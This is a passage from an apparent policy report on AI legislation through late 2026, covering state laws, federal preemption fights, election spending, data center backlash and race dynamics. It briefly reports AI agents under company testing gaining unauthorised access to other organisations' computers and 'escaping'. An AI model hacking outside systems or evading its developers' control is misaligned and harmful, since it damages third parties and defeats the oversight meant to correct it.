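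The penalties shrank too. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation.

Of the state laws discussed here, only SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, was in force that December.

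### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act was narrowed in a similar way, but only after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The new text is much closer to California's. It no longer forbids companies from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

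Some parts of New York's RAISE Act became stricter, even as others became weaker. The earlier text covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, while the final text covers those that affect more than 50. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write further rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office opened a registration website for the companies in November 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

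New York's AI safety law may do less than campaigners hope to bring AI accidents to public attention. Companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 hacked other companies but are not known to have injured anyone, so what they did probably would not have met that part of the definition, but might have met another.

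Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, owed less to the warnings of 2023 because it dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies would have had to assess such software for bias and run programmes to prevent it. Governor Jared Polis and others soon worried that the act went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*.

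Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when software influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and in some cases have a person review it. The new law drops the requirement to assess systems for bias in advance, but it has no exemption for small businesses, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) points out. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

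Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's original AI law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The lawsuits can't be the main reason for the change, since the first postponement came months before the federal government began its legal campaign against state AI laws, but they may have made legislators act faster.

### Federal attempts to override the states

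Congress has tried several times to preempt state AI laws but has not yet succeeded. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on such laws to a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was instrumental in defeating it, according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

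In November 2025, Republicans looked for another bill to which they could attach preemption of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed again. On 11 December, Trump instead signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

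An executive order can't cancel a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement saying that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

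Federal pressure can still stop a state bill. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that a bill to make AI companies publish safety plans was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and plans to reintroduce the bill.

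In March the White House proposed that Congress bar states from regulating the development of AI but let them keep their general consumer protection laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Local authorities would still decide where data centers could go. Voters would therefore keep a say over data centers, the part of the AI industry they were angriest about, while states would lose their power over how companies build advanced AI.

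The most important preemption bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California and New York. In November, Trahan proposed allowing states to set stricter rules than the federal ones, but not weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December.

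Supporters of preemption mainly argue that companies need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology lobby CCIA, said in December that conflicting state laws were hardest on small firms. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption. Fiefia, by contrast, objected even to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

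As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which makes a broad ban on state laws unlikely. But they will have only 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes there and the president's signature. A bill setting minimum federal standards could therefore also fail, in which case states could still pass their own AI laws and the administration could still sue them.

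### Did statutes last longer than executive action?

| Instrument | Binding? | What was weakened | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No | Later summits gave safety less emphasis | No legal force; Britain's testing institute continues |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Yes, while it lasted | Everything except the testing office | Revoked in January 2025 |
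| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Heaviest duties limited to the most powerful models | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Yes | Start dates postponed | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 1047 | Would have been | – | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No audits, shutdown rule or limit on releases, unlike SB 1047 | In force since January 2026 |
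| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Limit on releases removed, fines cut by 90% | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Yes | Duty to assess bias removed | Replaced; new version starts 1 January 2027 |

The statutes lasted longer than Biden's executive order, partly because statutes are harder to undo. Trump revoked the order with one signature, while the EU's institutions took about eight months to postpone part of the AI Act, and Colorado's legislators argued for two years before replacing their law.

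The comparison makes statutes look better than they are, though, because it leaves out the bills that never became law. By CCIA's count, legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12%. An executive order does not need to pass a legislature, where most bills fail, but a later president can easily revoke it. An order may still be worth having for a campaign whose allies will hold office for only a few more years, if it creates something the next government wants to keep. The American testing office survived because companies cooperated with it and national security officials found it useful.

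None of these statutes counts as durable legislation yet. The oldest rules in the table that are still in force, the EU's duties for general-purpose models, have applied for 16 months. New York's law hasn't taken effect, so no one has seen how it works in practice.

The American laws that survived were all narrower than the first proposals. California and New York dropped the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model and kept mostly disclosure requirements. The EU's law grew broader. Its first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, but the final version lets the Commission order a company to withdraw such a model from the market, though the Commission has not used that power.

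Newsom and Hochul knew about the danger when they chose narrower rules. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. Hochul signed a law that defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties and AI that evades its developer's control. Both governors agreed with part of the case for restraint but chose a remedy that the companies could accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Lobbying may explain this choice, particularly in California, whose budget depends on the technology industry's taxes. Newsom may also have sincerely thought that SB 1047 was the wrong remedy, in which case more awareness of the danger would not have changed his mind.

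## What governments did in 2026, when AI became an election issue

In the summer of 2026, AI systems that several companies were testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*, OpenAI disclosed one case on 21 July and Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July. Meta later acknowledged one too.

The disclosures meet most of Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event. They came suddenly, had no close precedent and suggested that worse could follow. But there were no known injuries, and the companies could prepare their accounts before the public heard anything, so the incidents are a milder test of the theory than an oil spill. By early December, four and a half months after the disclosures, Congress had passed no law on how companies build or test advanced AI. That is too soon to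 treat the lack of a law as evidence against Birkland's theory, since Congress took more than a year to pass its oil-pollution law after the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

### Congress after the disclosures

Some members of Congress reacted within days, and by 23 July they had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). That day Obernolte and Trahan also introduced the FRONTIER Act, the preemption bill that Broadband Breakfast calls the leading AI bill in the House.

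The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it after OpenAI's disclosure, but they drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). They had released that draft by 4 June, when Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it, almost seven weeks before the disclosure. As Kingdon would have expected, the proposal was already written, and the news gave its sponsors a good moment to introduce it.

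Pressure grew in September, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that lawmakers revived older bills within a week of those warnings. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their plan for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety measures and independent tests could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also supported slowing down.

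The incidents came first, which is consistent with the view that events decide policy. But much of the bipartisan activity came about seven weeks after the employees' warnings, which gave politicians roughly the message ControlAI wants them to hear. It is hard to say how much the incidents and the warnings each contributed, because the warnings might have attracted far less notice without the incidents.

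On 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, asking for quick action on AI oversight. They pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved. "The Congress may not receive another warning shot," they wrote, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

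ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* lists four of the bills the lawmakers wanted to speed up. One would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for what developers must publish about their training data and algorithms. Two others concern risk management and AI's environmental effects, and the fourth, the CREATE AI Act, would give more researchers access to computing power. None of these bills would stop a company from building a more dangerous system.

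Johnson cancelled the last day of votes before a recess that ran through the midterm elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Days earlier, he had said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. The ten signatories made up about 2% of the House, where the majority's leaders largely decide which bills get a vote. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and proposals, but the politicians in charge were unwilling to act.

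### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced on 3 September that they would introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls the legislation "forthcoming", and Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, noted that the full text was not yet public. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, when it still had no number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some accounts date the Act to the announcement and others to the unveiling.

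Besides the ban, the pause and the prison terms, the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to send the department their plans before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Existing models can deceive people, so the ban could cover systems that companies already sell, depending on how regulators interpret it.

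Walker calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thought the current path would most likely lead to existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". His group already worries about the danger, so more information about it would probably not persuade the group to support a ban.

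Politicians also had much easier ways to respond to the summer's incidents. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct a federal standards agency to publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams reports that companies would be free to ignore them.

### Which measures bind anyone

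In June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a process for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release. ExecutiveGov describes the process as voluntary. The order came before the disclosures, so it can't have been a response to them. That same month, the administration showed that it could bind a company by temporarily stopping people outside the United States from using Anthropic's Mythos model.

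The FRONTIER Act would require companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to undergo outside audits, publish information about risks and report incidents. Trahan is also adding rules for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement, and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. She had not released the full text of the new version by 29 November. Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

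| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Lets companies share models with the government before release | In effect | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires audits, risk disclosure and incident reports | Before the House; Trahan is rewriting it | Only if it passes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI | Not passed | Only if it passes |
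| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Creates a federal programme to assess AI systems | Not passed | Only if it passes |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Publishes guidelines for AI agents | Not passed | No, even if it passes |

Attention seems to have had its quickest effects where an existing AI law had already given officials the authority to respond. In October, the European Commission used powers it had held since August to send OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the escapes. Governor Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

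The next Congress may do more, but Democrats will need votes from at least four Republican senators to pass most bills and from at least 11 to override a Trump veto. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties. It plans to help write bills and to examine AI incidents quickly, but it is an informal group with no power to advance legislation.

A special committee on AI would have more influence. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out, but some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against the idea to protect their own authority. If Baumgartner and Jones are right that early arrangements can last for decades, the committee that takes charge of AI could shape policy long after the incidents of 2026 have left the news.

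### What the election money bought

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give money to candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation. It had raised $125 million, according to Scripps News, from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules. Its main fund had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

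Leading the Future had the better record on election day. The first three rows of the table use figures from NDTV Profit. The last two rows show how many of each network's candidates would have won if the money had had no effect and every candidate had started with the same chance.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
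| Spending divided by candidates | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |
| Wins expected if each had a 50% chance anyway | 24 | 8.5 |
| Wins expected if each had an 85% chance anyway | 41 | 14 |

A researcher would estimate how many seats the money gained by adding up each candidate's chance of winning without it and subtracting the total from the number who won. Leading the Future's money would appear to have gained 17 seats if its candidates each had an even chance without it, but none if each had an 85% chance. The second assumption is closer to the truth because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Public First's ten wins would be unremarkable if its candidates faced close races, and disappointing if they were strong favourites.

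The count was also incomplete, because news organisations had not yet called two of Leading the Future's races. Even if the network had won 48 races, some of the winners might not have voted against regulation. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but Donalds backed state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails" for AI. Many of its other candidates had little record on AI, so nobody knows how they will vote.

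The new House members Public First helped include a few who are likely to make a difference, among them Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's original AI law. Both know how to write an AI bill and have seen how companies fight one, though new members seldom control which bills come to a vote.

The most expensive contest between the two networks took place before the summer's incidents. Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat and made AI safety central to his campaign. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, while super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June by about 39% to 35%.

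The result is consistent with almost any view of how the spending affected the race. Lasher had worked for the district's retiring congressman, who endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave his campaign at least $10 million of support. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by making him famous, or his supporters' money may have outweighed them.

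Leading the Future probably also hoped to frighten other candidates. Politicians had reason to notice when Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown, who lost. Such deterrence could matter more than any single seat, but it would be hard to see because its main effect would be to keep bills from being introduced. There are signs that the spending against Bores backfired. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million, and Lasher promised in his victory speech not to follow the lead of AI companies on either side. Lasher also supports a national moratorium on data center construction.

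The industry also benefits from mostly needing to stop bills, an advantage that win rates don't measure. Public First's allies have to get a bill through both chambers and past the president, while Leading the Future's allies can succeed by blocking or weakening it at any one of those points. In the Senate, 41 members are usually enough to block a bill.

### What happened with data centers

Voters restricted data centers far more readily than Congress restricted AI. In November they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers, according to Talking Points Memo, though one of the 40, in Kansas, banned a type of battery storage instead. The measures included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban on construction in Ohio. The total depends on what is included: NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation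 In The New Congress* (2026) put the number of successful measures at more than 40.

A record of 40 out of 41 has some of the same problem as the super PACs' win rates, because opponents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they already have plenty of support. But the results would not be very surprising even without that advantage. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, 65% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. If opposition were 65% everywhere and people voted accordingly, every measure would pass.

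Some politicians acted before anyone voted. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, endorsed an "audit" of data center development while the state studied the effects, after his Democratic opponent accused him of being too sympathetic to data centers. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, signed an order with new rules for approving them after a Republican attacked him on the same grounds. New York and many local communities had also adopted moratoriums, pauses or audits by late August, according to Brookings. The threat of losing votes was enough to change policy under governors of both parties, as Culpepper would predict for an issue that has become salient.

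Public opinion changed quickly. In September 2025, a poll for the news site Heatmap found 44% of the public in favour of building data centers and 42% against. A year later, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates, and only 14% were willing to live near one.

### Why data centers and not superintelligence

Data centers were an easier target in at least three ways. First, a company needs local permits to build one, so a council or a majority of a town's voters can stop a project on their own. No town can stop a company from training a superintelligent system somewhere else, and even a national ban might only move the work abroad.

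The harms are also easier to see. Residents can hear a data center and read their electricity bills, while most of the benefits go to people who live elsewhere. Extinction would be far worse for them, but they have to imagine it, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Third, the remedy is simple, because voters can reject a building without having to define it. Sanders and Casar would need regulators to decide when an AI system matches or exceeds human abilities, possibly before its release.

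These explanations overlap, but what Congress did about data centers helps to separate them. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centers across the country until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI. The Senate sent it to a committee, and it has not become law (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). The noise and the electricity bills were the same, and the remedy was almost as simple. The main difference was that Congress rather than local officials had to agree to it. This suggests that local power was a large part of why the campaign succeeded, though a national halt is also a more drastic step than keeping a project out of one town.

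Congress then passed a bill that should help data centers. On 1 December, less than a month after the election, the House approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176, with the support of 46 Democrats. Trump was expected to sign it, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). The act sets deadlines for federal environmental reviews and shortens the time for many lawsuits, which should speed up the construction of power plants, pipelines and data centers. The advocacy group Our Revolution had warned its members that the AI and oil industries wanted the act passed before the new Democratic majority took office, according to Common Dreams.

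Voters' complaints did have some effect on the act, which makes large users of electricity help pay for grid upgrades. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave this as one of his reasons for supporting it, according to *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (Neenan, 2026). Congress could therefore respond to anger about electricity bills while helping companies build faster. The act deals with federal reviews, so towns should still be able to use their own zoning rules.

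Some campaigners hope to turn anger about data centers into restraint on AI itself. Sanders's March bill would directly tie the two by blocking new construction until an AI safety law is in place. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, opposed local data centers and called for a pause in AI development. Local restrictions could slow the industry if enough places adopted them, since companies need the computing power. But a company that can't build in one county can look for another. After the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build abroad.

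The local victories may not last either. Maine's moratorium runs for only 180 days and could expire before summer 2027 unless someone extends it.

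## When attention speeds AI development instead of restraining it

Anger about data centers slowed some construction in 2026, but attention to superintelligence might speed up AI development. If an awareness campaign convinces politicians that superintelligence is possible, they may conclude that their country has to build it first, and the danger the campaign warned about would then arrive sooner.

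### From "dangerous" to "build it first"

Some people who take extinction risk seriously object that warning others about AI could speed its development. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, published on Cold Takes in January 2023. To convince a friend that building AI hastily is dangerous, he argued, you first have to convince them that AI will be enormously powerful. The power is easier to grasp than the danger, so the friend may accept only that part and rush to help the right country build it first. Karnofsky worried most about national security officials, whose attitude he summed up as "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first." He wrote that he had seen this happen several times but gave no examples.

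awestover, in *AI xrisk*, blames the comparison with weapons. If AI is like a weapon, what matters is who holds it. An AI that escapes human control would threaten its makers as much as anyone else.

Learning how powerful AI might become can lead people to pursue it instead of trying to slow it down. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, writings that warned of AI doom inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk that later emerged in a lawsuit, Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI and thought that someone other than Google should build it first. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task.

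A leader may understand the risk and still want to race. Suppose a leader thinks superintelligence has a chance c of causing extinction whoever builds it, and that living under a rival's superintelligence would be a fraction h as bad as extinction. If the leader's country holds back and the rival goes ahead, the expected harm is c + (1 − c)h. If the country races and wins, the expected harm is the chance of extinction from a rushed project.

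With c at 10% and h at 50%, holding back has an expected harm of 0.55, so racing looks better unless rushing raises the chance of extinction above 55%. Even with c at 90%, racing looks better unless rushing raises that chance above 95%. But if both countries stop, the expected harm is zero. Telling this leader about extinction risk would change little unless the leader also came to expect the rival to stop.

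The calculation overstates the case for racing because it assumes the country is sure to win and leaves out the risk of war. A rival that expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

### Sputnik

The best-known case of alarm starting a race is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. President Eisenhower was not especially worried and wanted to limit spending. The historian Robert Divine describes how Eisenhower failed to calm the country while Senator Lyndon Johnson held hearings that kept up the pressure. In 1958 the United States founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and passed a law to fund more science education. Walter McDougall sees this as the start of a lasting shift toward technology directed by the government. Barbara Barksdale Clowse's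 study of the education law shows that its supporters had wanted federal aid to education for years and used Sputnik to get it, much as Kingdon would expect.

Sputnik, however, was a rival's success. The AI agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 belonged to American companies, so they gave Americans no reason to fear falling behind. A closer parallel to Sputnik came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones, and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Both cases suggest that news of a rival's progress encourages a race. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of warnings that AI could kill the people who build it.

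### What Trump did

Trump was talking about "super-duper AI" by June 2024, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Trump's Anti-Regulation Pitch Is Exactly What the AI Industry Wants to Hear* (2024). In office, he made leading the world in AI a goal of federal policy. A Sun Journal opinion piece compared his Genesis Mission, a 2025 programme to apply AI to science, to a new Manhattan Project.

When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. On 19 September, Trump announced an "AI Force", modelled on his Space Force. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown* reports that he dismissed the fear that superintelligence could threaten human existence as a hoax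 and predicted that AI might make up 25% of the economy. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports that by early October the AI Force had become the Super Intelligence Force, whose job was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World".

Trump responded to a series of warnings about AI by setting up a body to promote it. He denied the danger and had signed an order to promote AI as early as 2019, so his wish to race did not come from campaigners convincing him that superintelligence was coming. The warnings also produced a small concession. That same week, AI companies agreed to voluntary standards, including work with independent auditors and efforts to stop their tools from hacking other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

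Trump's position on China moved further. When President Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September and asked that AI stay "under human control", Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). His officials were less dismissive and had just held a first AI dialogue with China. Roytburg (2026) contrasts that dialogue with Trump's public refusals in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was ahead (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

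On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that the trouble with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". He said he and Xi had therefore agreed on "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Trump responded to the concern by offering limits, whereas the race objection predicts that a leader who takes superintelligence more seriously will want to build it faster.

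It was only a remark, and a series of technology outages at home or the midterm results may explain it better than any new belief about AI. He also kept competing. He still wanted more data centers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

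### Europe and China

European leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November 2026, at first seems to fit the objection better. Before the meeting, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said leaders would also discuss AI escaping control, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that the head of the French AI company Mistral joined a session on competitiveness, and that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned about extinction, joined one on AI's effects on society.

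All the sums that came out of Dublin were for capacity. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* lists about €30 billion for seven large computing centers and an estimated need for at least €500 billion in wider investment. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, suggested that the EU promote international standards for the safety of advanced systems through bodies such as the G7 and the United Nations.

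However, leaders were mainly worried about depending on foreign suppliers, and von der Leyen had announced the first of these computing centers in February 2025, well before the alarm of 2026. The EU already had a binding law on the most capable models, so it had less left to do on safety than the United States, but it had much more to do on computing power.

China's government responded to the American warnings by talking about control. On 15 September its foreign ministry called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). Two months later, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals people did not intend and threaten human survival.

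*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view. The essay supports letting industry experiment within firm safety limits and doesn't ask anyone to slow down. It suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. China also has a selfish reason to favour international rules, because a country that is behind gains if the leader has to slow down.

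None of these leaders publicly argued that superintelligence might kill everyone and that their country should therefore build it first. They justified speed by citing growth, independence or a rival. That counts somewhat against the strongest version of the objection, but Karnofsky's examples were private, and a leader who reasoned this way might not say so publicly.

### When one party takes up the issue

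Attention can also backfire by making restraint one party's cause. In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht argues that once an AI issue draws public attention, politicians attach it to the fights they already have. For Senator Sanders, AI is another case of corporations endangering the public. Support for an AI law then depends more on how voters feel about Sanders's wider programme or the economy than on whether the law would work. Leicht had already argued against a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), and would rather see the industry and its critics compromise out of public view.

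Trump and his allies have tried to make the issue partisan. In a post on 19 September, Trump listed the attack on AI, alongside global warming, among "hoaxes" he blamed on the left (Earle, 2026, *Trump announces creation of 'AI Force'*, New York Post). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, attributed the demand for a pause to Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren and said a pause would "hand the frontier to China" (*From 'hoax' to 'AI Force'*, Financial Express).

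Voters had not clearly followed them by October, when majorities in both parties still wanted more regulation. Partisanship can also develop with little publicity. Legislators' votes on state AI bills were already more partisan than average in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

Leicht's more convincing point is that a broad coalition can block something more easily than it can pass something. Nashville musicians and people who fear extinction could unite against a moratorium on state AI laws, but they agree on little else. Leicht's remedy, quiet negotiation, is harder to accept. If Culpepper is right, that is where companies do best, and Leicht admits that it would delay the public's say.

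### When companies fight back

Companies can learn from publicity that regulation is coming. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes how supporters of the AI industry copied the cryptocurrency lobby by setting up super PACs to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. These super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars in 2026.

The timing suggests that the AI industry was responding more to legislation than to publicity. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, when AI was not much of an election issue. Companies are likely to fight any bill that would cost them a lot, so a campaign can avoid provoking them only if it never produces such a bill. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* expects policy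 to favour faster development unless the public mobilises on a large scale.

Attention has divided the industry too. Anthropic pays for much of the network opposing Leading the Future, and Altman and Musk backed a slower pace. But such support can arouse suspicion, as when Vice President JD Vance told reporters that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The New Republic interprets his remark as a worry that large firms want rules that favour them over competitors.

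### Who explains AI to governments

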